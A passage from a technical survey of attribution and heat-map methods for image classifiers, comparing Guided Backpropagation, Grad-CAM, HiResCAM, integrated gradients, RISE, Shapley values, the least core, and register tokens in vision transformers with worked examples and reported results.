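A two-pixel patch (1, 0) and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) show why. Only the first two filters respond positively, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. An ordinary gradient sums the active filters after multiplying them by positive and negative weights from later layers, which produces noise in a random network. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative terms, so with many filters the sum points towards the patch.

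Small filters make this easier. On the order of a thousand colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels are enough for a close copy. In a random network where each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did.

Trained networks recover only part of the image, because their early filters respond to edges and drop smooth patches. Sharp blades of grass should therefore stand out more in the maps than a clear sky. The maps still depend little on the class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between randomly chosen classes changed the maps of Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet far less than it changed gradient maps. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two barely did.

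*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found the same kind of fault in many more methods. The maps of Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad, PatternAttribution and several forms of relevance propagation hardly depended on the network's later layers, which choose between the classes. Of the tested methods that alter backpropagation, only DeepLIFT avoided this fault. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

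When relevance propagation keeps only positive contributions, the maps for different classes provably become similar, because each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, which mixes them. Suppose every layer has two units and each passes two thirds of its score to one unit below and one third to the other. Scores that start as (1, 0) for "cat" become (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and (0.502, 0.498) after five, while scores of (0, 1) for "dog" end up as (0.498, 0.502). The two maps are then almost the same. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were also nearly identical.

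PatternNet fails for a related reason. Its patterns tend towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the patterns of different neurons resemble each other. This fits Budding and colleagues' finding that PatternNet mostly reproduced the background of brain scans. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Grad-CAM do not have this fault.

Kim and colleagues had concluded that RectGrad responds to the class, because its maps often changed when a small alteration to an image changed the network's answer. But such an alteration also changes which neurons are active, and that alone could change the map. Sixt and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the image fixed and changing only the class or the later layers.

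A highlight from these methods thus mainly reflects the image and the network's early filters, and does not show that the highlighted region supports the class or is related to the label.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) interpret these maps more favourably, as pictures of the input information that the network uses rather than as scores. They extend the image-recovery theorem to RectGrad and relevance propagation. In VGG-16, the maps of a bird showed the leaves and branches around it when the weights were random, but mostly the bird's edges when the weights were trained. Zheng and colleagues infer that the background disappears from the maps because it fails to activate the later layers.

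That conflicts with Kim and colleagues' impression that networks keep background features as often as object features. Both observations come from looking at example images, and the networks were different, so neither is conclusive. Zheng and colleagues showed that the mixing of scores is not the whole explanation. If it were, changing the top layers should not affect the map, but deleting most of the weights in those layers removed much of the map's content.

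Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, replace the fixed rules with filters learned separately for each image. Their method splits the output into evidence for the class, $y^+$, evidence against it, $y^-$, and a remainder, $y^{\sim}$, by minimising

$$y^- - y^+ + |y^{\sim}|$$

It then leaves the remainder out of the map. In one example, a dog gets positive scores, a cat beside it gets negative scores and the background stays blank. However, the remainder does not include suppressors. For the model $x_1 - x_2$ with inputs of 4 and 3 and one hidden unit for each input, the best split is 4 for the class and −3 against it, so the map still marks the suppressor.

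### Pooling over positions

Grad-CAM avoids the early layers altogether. It stops at a late convolutional layer, where each channel $k$ holds a coarse grid of activations $A^k_{ij}$. It averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions in a channel and uses the result as that channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heat}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

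Suppose there is only one channel, and its two positions have activations (2, 2) and gradients (1, 0). Averaging the gradients gives a weight of 0.5, so the heat is (1, 1), although the second position has no effect on the output. If the first position is on a dog and the second is on the lawn, the map highlights both equally.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply the activations and gradients position by position and only then add up the channels:

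$$\text{heat}_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives (2, 0) in the example. Averaging can also hide contributions when gradients cancel out. With gradients of (1, −1), the average is zero and Grad-CAM shows nothing, while HiResCAM gives (2, −2). In one of Draelos and Carin's photographs, Grad-CAM marked only a potted plant, but HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

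If HiResCAM uses the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows, it provably marks only positions that raise the class score. Its scores before any clipping then add up to the logit, apart from a constant. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers or for networks that end in several fully connected layers.

The fault in Grad-CAM also depends on the network. Many networks average each channel over all positions before the final layer, so the gradient is the same everywhere in a channel and Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change it. *Grad-CAM* (2016) derives its formula for these networks, as a generalisation of an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). In these networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer.

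To test Grad-CAM where the gradients do differ, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose output does not depend on the bottom of an image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer has 14 rows, and permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows to zero. The remaining rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output.

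The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made images with two objects of the same class, one of them in the unseen part. They measured how much of each map fell in that part by dividing the length of the vector of scores there by the length of the vector of scores for the whole map.

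Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, score how much attribution maps highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the model's answer. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 out of 100 on images made by joining ImageNet photographs and 21.6 on computer-generated images. A uniform map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM favoured the part the model could see but still highlighted some of the rest. Several variants did worse, including Grad-CAM++ at about 29 and Opti-CAM at about 32. EigenCAM scored above 50 on both sets, worse than a uniform map, while HiResCAM scored exactly zero.

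These highlights are artefacts of the attribution method. They show that the highlighted area contains a feature the network may use elsewhere in the image, but not that the network uses that area or that the area is related to the label.

HiResCAM's maps are incomplete despite its zero. Its gradients vanish in all nine blocked rows, which correspond to the bottom 144 pixel rows. About 90 of those pixel rows can still influence the output, perhaps only slightly, through the cells above the blocked rows, but HiResCAM leaves most of those 90 blank.

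Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem arises before any training. They consider a simple network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the image. If the other weights are random with variance $\tau^2$ and there are $V > 20$ filters, then

$$E[\text{heat}_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|$$

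where $m$ is the image patch at that position, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the grid before and after pooling. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, in the lower half as well as the upper.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment. In a random network, the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is above zero only because the final ReLU removes the negative values. The theorem therefore does not imply that every such network marks every unseen object. The experiment with the trained VGG-16 shows that the problem persists in a useful classifier.

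### Gradients collected along a path

Integrated gradients satisfies the rule that Grad-CAM breaks, but it runs the network on images that no camera would produce. With a black baseline, these images are copies of the photograph at every brightness from 0% to 100%. Because of completeness, the scores include output changes that occur while the picture is still almost black.

Let $x_1$ be the visibility of the dog and $x_2$ that of the grass, each from 0 to 1, and let the logit be

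$$S = x_1 + 3x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$$

The grass has no effect if the dog is absent or fully visible. It matters only when the dog is half faded, which never happens in a real photograph. Integrated gradients nevertheless gives the grass

$$\int_0^1 3\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

and the dog the other 0.5. The highlight on the grass describes the model's function, but only its behaviour on unnatural images.

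Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found signs of this in real networks. In one example, the output had almost stopped changing by the time the photograph reached 30% of its full brightness, but the gradients stayed large for the rest of the path. Positive and negative contributions from irrelevant pixels can cancel in the total while each remains visible in the map. Each pixel's own contributions accumulated along the path instead of cancelling, because the gradients at different points were correlated.

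Their method, Guided IG, uses the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it considers only the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, and moves the tenth of them with the smallest absolute gradients towards the photograph. In the example above, the gradient for the grass is zero at the start, so Guided IG reveals all the grass first and assigns it no credit. It then reveals the dog and gives it the full score of 1.

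The same rule can hide a real dependence. Suppose the logit is $S = 0.1x_1 + x_1x_2$, so that the network needs the grass to recognise the dog. Removing the grass lowers the logit from 1.1 to 0.1. Guided IG again reveals the grass first, while the grass's gradient is zero, and attributes nothing to it. Ordinary integrated gradients, although noisier, reveals the shortcut by attributing 0.6 to the dog and 0.5 to the grass.

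The map also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black dog on a sunlit lawn gets hardly any credit, because its pixels barely differ from the baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared maps made with a black baseline, the average of maps made with black and white baselines, and the average of maps made with two random baselines. The table shows how well the maps separated the regions that people had marked as relevant from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The retina photographs were used to test a network that detects diabetic eye disease.

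| Method and images | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Guided IG, ImageNet | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients, retina | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Guided IG, retina | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors, retina | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

Random baselines improved integrated gradients on ImageNet but made it worse on the retina photographs, so no baseline was best for both. Guided IG did poorly on the retina photographs until Kapishnikov and colleagues added anchors, which force the guided path to pass through certain points on the straight path.

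These scores measure how well the maps agree with people, not with the network. With a black baseline, an edge detector that ignored the network scored 0.610 on the same ImageNet images, not far below integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM scored 0.761 despite its averaging fault. In a second test, which did not rely on human judgement, Kapishnikov and colleagues followed paths from a photograph through two random points and back, for which the average score over all possible paths is zero. On the three networks they tested, Guided IG's squared error was 19%, 24% and 28% of that of integrated gradients. Its scores are therefore less sensitive to the choice of path, but they can still miss parts of the input that the network depends on.

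Reveal-IG, the method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replaces each image on the path with a large set of noisy ones. It starts with pure noise, then gradually moves each pixel's average towards its value in the photograph while reducing the noise, though never to zero. The scores measure how the network's average output changes along the path. Averaging reduces the effect of any one strange image, although the noisy images are not natural either.

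The paper measured the share of positive attribution inside object outlines for ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, using about 900 ImageNet images for each.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 52% | 47% |
| Blur-IG, which starts from a blurred photograph | 57% | 52% |
| Guided IG | 58% | 51% |
| Integrated decision gradients | 61% | 54% |
| Reveal-IG | 60% | 55% |

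The margins of error are one to two percentage points, so the last two methods are close on both networks. The choice of path matters, since the network and photographs were the same for every method. But even the best methods left about 40% of the positive attribution outside the object, and the outlines don't show whether this is noise or background that the network uses.

The paper also recorded when each method collects its attribution. Integrated gradients, Guided IG and Blur-IG collect most of it early, far from the actual photograph, while Reveal-IG collects most of it late. Early collection alone can't explain the background highlights, although the pattern in these four methods seems to support the idea that early images cause them. Integrated decision gradients gives extra weight to the parts of the path where the logit changes fastest and collects its attribution earliest of all,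 yet it had the highest share inside the objects on ResNet-50.

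## Masking methods and the averaging of contexts

Masking methods assign credit using copies of a photograph with parts missing, rather than the dimmed copies that integrated gradients uses. They need only the model's outputs, and they differ from one another mainly in which copies they compare.

### Hiding one region or many

Occlusion hides one region at a time. If $N$ is the set of all regions and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, region $i$ scores

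$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Hiding one region at a time measures each region's effect only when the rest of the photograph is visible, so it misses duplicated evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for a logit of 5, hiding one dog leaves the logit at 5, and both dogs score zero. Shapley values average each region's effect over contexts (sets of other visible regions) of every size, and give each dog 2.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which sets out a common framework for methods that hide parts of the input, shows that LIME's linear model can reproduce either set of scores, depending on how it weights the masked copies.

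RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's score as the average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$a_i = E[v(S) \mid i \in S]$$

One way to make a mask is to take a small grid, make each cell visible with probability $p$, enlarge the grid with soft edges and shift it by a random number of pixels. This avoids masking pixels independently, which would require more samples because there are so many possible masks, and which could greatly alter a network's output through slight, scattered changes.

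### Credit for being visible together

Suppose a photograph is divided into nine cells, one showing a dog and eight showing grass, and the model outputs 1 whenever the dog's cell is visible and 0 otherwise. With $p = 0.5$, the dog's cell gets a RISE score of 1. But the dog is visible in half of the masks that show a given grass cell, so each grass cell scores 0.5. Misplaced mass is 4 out of 5, or 80%, although the grass has no effect on the output. With $p = 0.9$, each grass cell scores 0.9 and is hard to distinguish from the dog.

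Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, demonstrates this on an image with a dog in the top cell, a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. As the share of visible cells rose, the bottom-left cell's score for "dog" approached that of the dog's cell. The cat's cell was less affected, because showing the cat lowers the probability of "dog". Neutral background is therefore more prone to this error than an object of another class. Competition between classes can also lower the scores of relevant regions. When most of a photograph of a bull mastiff stayed visible, the dog's eyes and snout scored low, which Sakowicz explains by noting that they also suggest a pug or a Shih-Tzu. Sakowicz recommends keeping 20% to 50% of the image visible.

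It also says that the false credit shrinks as the number of masks grows, but only the part due to chance does. In the nine-cell example, a grass cell's score varies by chance around 0.5, by about 0.09 with 100 masks and 0.01 with 8,000, but its average stays at 0.5 however many masks one uses.

This offset makes it hard to tell where the background begins. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports RISE scores from 0.016 to 0.023 for one image and from 0.375 to 0.550 for another, so no fixed threshold separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. Hatakeyama and colleagues therefore subtract from each pixel's score the average output over the masks that hide it. The grass then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the dog 1 − 0 = 1. They prove that a pixel always scores zero if hiding it never changes the output. With $p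 = 0.5$ and independent regions, the corrected score is the Banzhaf value, which weights every context equally. The related Shapley value instead gives each size of context the same total weight.

Corrected RISE, like LIME with its super-pixels, can't separate pixels that it always hides together, such as those of the dog's ear and the grass in the same grid cell. The random shifts spread their shared credit into a halo around the dog.

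Because masked images differ from a network's training data, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modifies RISE to weight each masked image by how closely it resembles normal data. This may reduce the influence of unusual images, but a cell with no effect on the output would still get a positive score, because a weighted average of positive outputs is positive.

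### A region that helps only in partial images

Some regions do change the output, but in a direction that depends on what else is visible. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call a region $D$ a contextual distractor for a class if adding it to the rest of the full image lowers the class's logit by at least some amount $\gamma > 0$:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus D) \le -\gamma$$

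The predicted label may stay the same. Unlike a plain distractor, such a region may carry information about the label.

As an example, let $a$ and $b$ be the front and back halves of a dog and let $D$ be a leash on the lawn. The "dog" logit depends on what is visible:

| Visible regions | Without the leash | With the leash |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the dog | 0 | 2 |
| One half of the dog | 1 | 3 |
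| The whole dog | 5 | 4 |

The leash adds 2 to the "dog" logit when at most half of the dog is visible and subtracts 1 when the whole dog is visible. The Shapley value averages over orders in which the leash is added first, second or last equally often, so the leash scores (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1. A heat map would show it as evidence for "dog", although removing it from the actual photograph would raise the logit.

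| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| RISE, $p = 0.5$ | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Corrected RISE (Banzhaf value) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Only occlusion gives the leash a negative score. The positive scores measure the leash's average effect over many partly hidden versions of the photograph. They are not artefacts of the methods, because the output does depend on the leash.

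### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core, another idea from game theory, as a complement to averaging. It treats the scores $x_i$ as payments that must add up to the output for the full image. Each group of regions compares its total payment with what it would earn alone, and the least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S$$

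In the example, the leash alone scores 2 and the two halves of the dog together score 5, but the total to divide between them is only 4. Their shortfalls add up to 3, so the larger shortfall is at least 1.5. Giving the leash 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the dog the remaining 3.5 achieves this minimum.

The leash's least-core score is half its Shapley value but still positive. So a least-core map can give a contextual distractor less credit without showing that it lowers the logit.

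The least core also leaves some scores undetermined. The front half of the dog could get anything from 1 to 2.5, and the back half would get the rest. Software therefore needs another rule, called a selector. A common one minimises the sum of the squared scores, which here gives each half 1.75.

### When averaging gives more credit

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much more credit an averaging method gives a contextual distractor than the least core does. Suppose the image has $m$ regions besides $D$, and let $r_j$ be the average effect of adding $D$ when $j$ of them are visible. Their assumption, average marginal monotonicity, is that this effect never rises as more of the image appears:

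$$r_0 \ge r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_m$$

In the leash example, the averages are 2, 2 and −1. Let $w_j$ be the total weight that the averaging method gives to contexts of size $j$, which is $1/(m+1)$ for Shapley values. The bound can then be written as

$$\phi_D - x_D \ge \sum_{j=0}^{m} w_j\,(r_j - r_m) - \varepsilon^*$$

where $\phi_D$ is the averaged score, $x_D$ is any least-core score and $\varepsilon^*$ is the smallest possible largest shortfall. The proof is short. The rest of the image must get at least $v(N \setminus D) - \varepsilon^*$, which leaves at most $r_m + \varepsilon^*$ for $D$, and subtracting this from the averaged score gives the bound. For the leash it is (3 + 3 + 0)/3 − 1.5 = 0.5, exactly the difference between 1 and 0.5.

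This inequality holds even without the monotonicity assumption. The assumption ensures that no term in the sum is negative, and Nagarajan and colleagues use it to prove that shifting weight towards larger contexts never increases the gap.

The guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. If a blank image scores zero, $\varepsilon^*$ must be at least $(r_0 - r_m)/2$ because of the attributions to $D$ and to the rest of the image. When the effect of $D$ falls in equal steps, the sum for Shapley values is also $(r_0 - r_m)/2$, so the theorem guarantees no gap. It guarantees one only if the effect of $D$ persists until much of the image is visible, as the leash's does. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their experiments as nearly linear, although they plot it against the logit of the context instead of its size. The main evidence for a gap in real classifiers therefore comes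 from their measurements.

### A red marker on cats and dogs

A controlled test used classifiers trained on photographs of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog image, 30% of the cat images and no bird images. If the classes are equally large, only 23% of marked images show a cat, so the marker is evidence against "cat". It may still raise the "cat" logit when little else is visible, perhaps because it rules out birds.

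They divided each image into 64 patches, measured the marker's effect on the "cat" logit in 2,000 random contexts, and ranked the contexts from weakest to strongest by their own "cat" logit. For each network, they kept 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the logit in the weakest fifth of contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. In these images, the marker's average effect was 0.35 in weak contexts and −0.37 in strong ones for ResNet-50, and 0.92 and −1.33 for the transformer ViT-B/16.

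The next table gives the average score of the patches that overlapped the marker by at least 40%, across 74 images for ResNet-50 and 80 for ViT-B/16.

| Network | Least core | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

Both averaging methods gave the marker more credit than the least core did, but for ResNet-50 most of the gap disappeared with Banzhaf values. Banzhaf contexts usually contain about half of the patches, while Shapley contexts can be any size with equal probability, so they are more often nearly empty. When Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as a single region and raised each other patch's chance of being visible from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50 and from 1.742 to −0.093 for ViT-B/16. An averaging method that uses images with most patches visible can thus give a contextual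 distractor less credit than the least core does.

The experiment is also a weaker test of the theorem than it appears. The least core has one constraint for every group of patches, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ in all, so the researchers sampled 6,400 groups, giving each patch a one-half chance of being included in each group. Nearly all of these groups contain between 20 and 44 patches, so the sample almost certainly omitted the constraint on the complete image without the marker, which the proof depends on.

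### Fire on a stove and a flag on a pole

For natural images, Nagarajan and colleagues used Salient ImageNet, which marks the image features that matter to a classifier and records whether people consider them part of the main object. They selected features that most annotators judged not to be part of the object, located them again with separate software, and divided each photograph into 49 patches.

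They kept a region only if, on average, it raised the correct class's logit in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones, and if the effect had the expected sign in at least 60% of the contexts of each kind. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, all in correctly classified photographs. For comparison, they took 200 randomly placed regions per network that affected the output but did not show this reversal.

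| Network and regions | Shapley | Least core | Share with higher Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contextual distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, contextual distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, random regions | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a strong context lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire still scored 3.60 with Shapley values and 0.85 with the least core. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding a US flag lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag scored 3.76 with Shapley values and 1.77 with the least core. As with the leash, the least core scores were lower but still positive.

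Because of the selection, these results do not show how common contextual distractors are in photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the results describe only the selected regions, and that the comparison with random regions does not prove that the reversal causes the gap. The selection may also exaggerate the reversal, because it ranks contexts by $v(T)$, the logit before adding the region, and the measured effect is $v(T \cup D) - v(T)$. If a context's logit is unusually high for incidental reasons, adding anything will tend to lower it.

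### Computing the least core, and the case for averaging

Sampling constraints is necessary in practice for images, but it makes harmful regions harder to find. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, using 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players in place of regions. With every constraint included, the least core with the smallest squared scores ranked harmful players with a perfect average precision of 1, compared with 0.794 for Shapley values. With 10% of the constraints, the least core's average precision fell to 0.879 for harmful players but only to 0.983 for useful ones.

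The choice of selector also affects the scores. In a game with four useful players and two identical harmful ones, a standard solver without a selector gave the harmful players 5 and −25, so one of them looked helpful. Minimising the squared scores gave both −10, but gave all four useful players 17.5, although their individual contributions ranged from 6 to 14. The nucleolus, which also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, gave the harmful players −10 each and kept the useful ones in the right order. Kera and colleagues acknowledge that the practical advantages of the least core over Shapley values are not yet fully understood.

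There is also a good case for averaging, because the leash helps the model when a hedge hides half of the dog, and a score based only on the complete photograph would miss this. Nagarajan and colleagues make the same point against methods that put nearly all their weight on large contexts. A positive Shapley score is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the model can use leashes as evidence. To find out whether this leash raised this photograph's logit, the engineer can run the model with and without the leash, without computing Shapley values or the least core, though the result still depends on what replaces the leash.

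## Background tokens in vision transformers

In a vision transformer processing a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the token for a patch of lawn can come to hold information about the dog or the whole photograph. A heat map that highlights this patch may correctly describe the network's calculation but mark pixels that aren't the source of the information.

### From attention to a heat map

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 gives 196 tokens. In every layer, each token then collects information from the others through a step called attention. The layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token, compares token $i$'s query with all the keys, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

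$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{token } i \text{ receives } \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. To classify the image, a network either averages the final patch tokens or uses an extra class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes the class token approach.

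Software usually draws an attention map by averaging the class token's last-layer attention weights over the heads and laying them out on the grid of patches. This treats the network's final representation as a weighted average of local patch features, which *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) calls the "patch integration assumption". The assumption requires each token to still describe its own patch in the last layer.

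Attention rollout tries to trace the information back through all the layers. With $A_l$ as the weights of layer $l$, averaged over the heads, it computes

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of each token that bypasses the attention step unchanged.

### Tokens that stop describing their patch

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The spots often lay on plain background, and the tokens at those spots had vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, most tokens had a length, or norm, below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, which is about six tokens in an image of 256 patches.

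These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40 and about a third of the way through training. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes. Darcet and colleagues also found them in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, but not in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The tokens occurred mainly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, and more often near the edges of the image than in the centre.

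To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
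| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

High-norm tokens contained less information about their own patch and more about the whole image, although the gain on ImageNet was small. Darcet and colleagues infer that large networks learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. The linear models show that the tokens contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

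*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the patch's own content gets lost. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, often misidentifies an object when someone has written another word on it. In a test on about 1,000 photographs, such writing misled CLIP 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues made high-norm tokens appear at the patches with the writing, that rate fell to 7.5%. Painting over the writing instead lowered it to 7.6%.

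For example, suppose a vision transformer has three tokens, for a dog patch, a grass patch and the class. In the first layer, the grass token puts all its attention on the dog token, while the other two attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token puts 0.9 of its attention on the grass token and 0.1 on the dog token, so the attention map shows 90% grass. But if the grass token has replaced its own content with the dog's, everything the class token collects comes from the dog. Rollout assigns 55% of the patch attribution to the dog and 45% to the grass, because it is calculated as if every token kept half of its own content.

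### Registers

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues append a few learnable vectors, called registers, to the patch tokens at the input. They train the network from scratch with these extra tokens and discard them at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four, which added less than 2% to the computation. The high norms then appeared only in the registers.

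Adding registers had a large effect on LOST, an algorithm that locates objects without labels by comparing patch features. On the VOC 2007 photographs, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors, where the high-norm tokens did not stand out even without registers. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%.

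Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register without retraining. In OpenCLIP, the high norms appeared just after the sixth layer's feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, and fewer than ten neurons seemed to cause them. The method finds such neurons by averaging each neuron's activity at the high-norm positions over many images and selecting those with the highest averages. It then adds one blank token, copies each selected neuron's highest activity to that token and sets the neuron to zero for all other tokens. With DINOv2, this raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, it again made almost no difference.

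Cleaner maps did not always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues divided attention maps into foreground and background and compared them with object outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. With the added token, the overlap (intersection over union) rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. For DINOv2 with trained registers, the overlap was lower, at 33.9%, although the share of correctly assigned pixels rose from 87.6% to 91.4%.

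A clean map can also leave out more of the calculation. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* reports that in large models with registers, the output depends mainly on information from the registers, so the attention map does not accurately reflect how the network combines local information. If the class token puts 70% of its attention on registers and 30% on patches, the map shows only the 30%, usually rescaled to full brightness. The registers' content also came from patches, but the map does not show which ones. Some newer networks rely on registers even more. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between the images of a sequence and keeps them for later tasks.

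### Which networks have high-norm tokens

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more networks. They distinguish tokens that receive a lot of attention from tokens with long vectors, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as the same. The two groups are nearly identical in the giant version of DINOv2. In the large version, however, a token with a vector of ordinary length can dominate the attention map, so checking vector length alone would miss it.

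Small networks can have high-norm tokens too. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as the much larger "huge" version. DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 had none that stood out.

For the next comparison, Baxevanakis and colleagues took the 2% of tokens with the highest vector norms in each network, whether or not those norms were outliers. The table gives the accuracy of linear models trained on ordinary and on high-norm tokens.

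| Network | Position: ordinary | Position: high-norm | Image class: ordinary | Image class: high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

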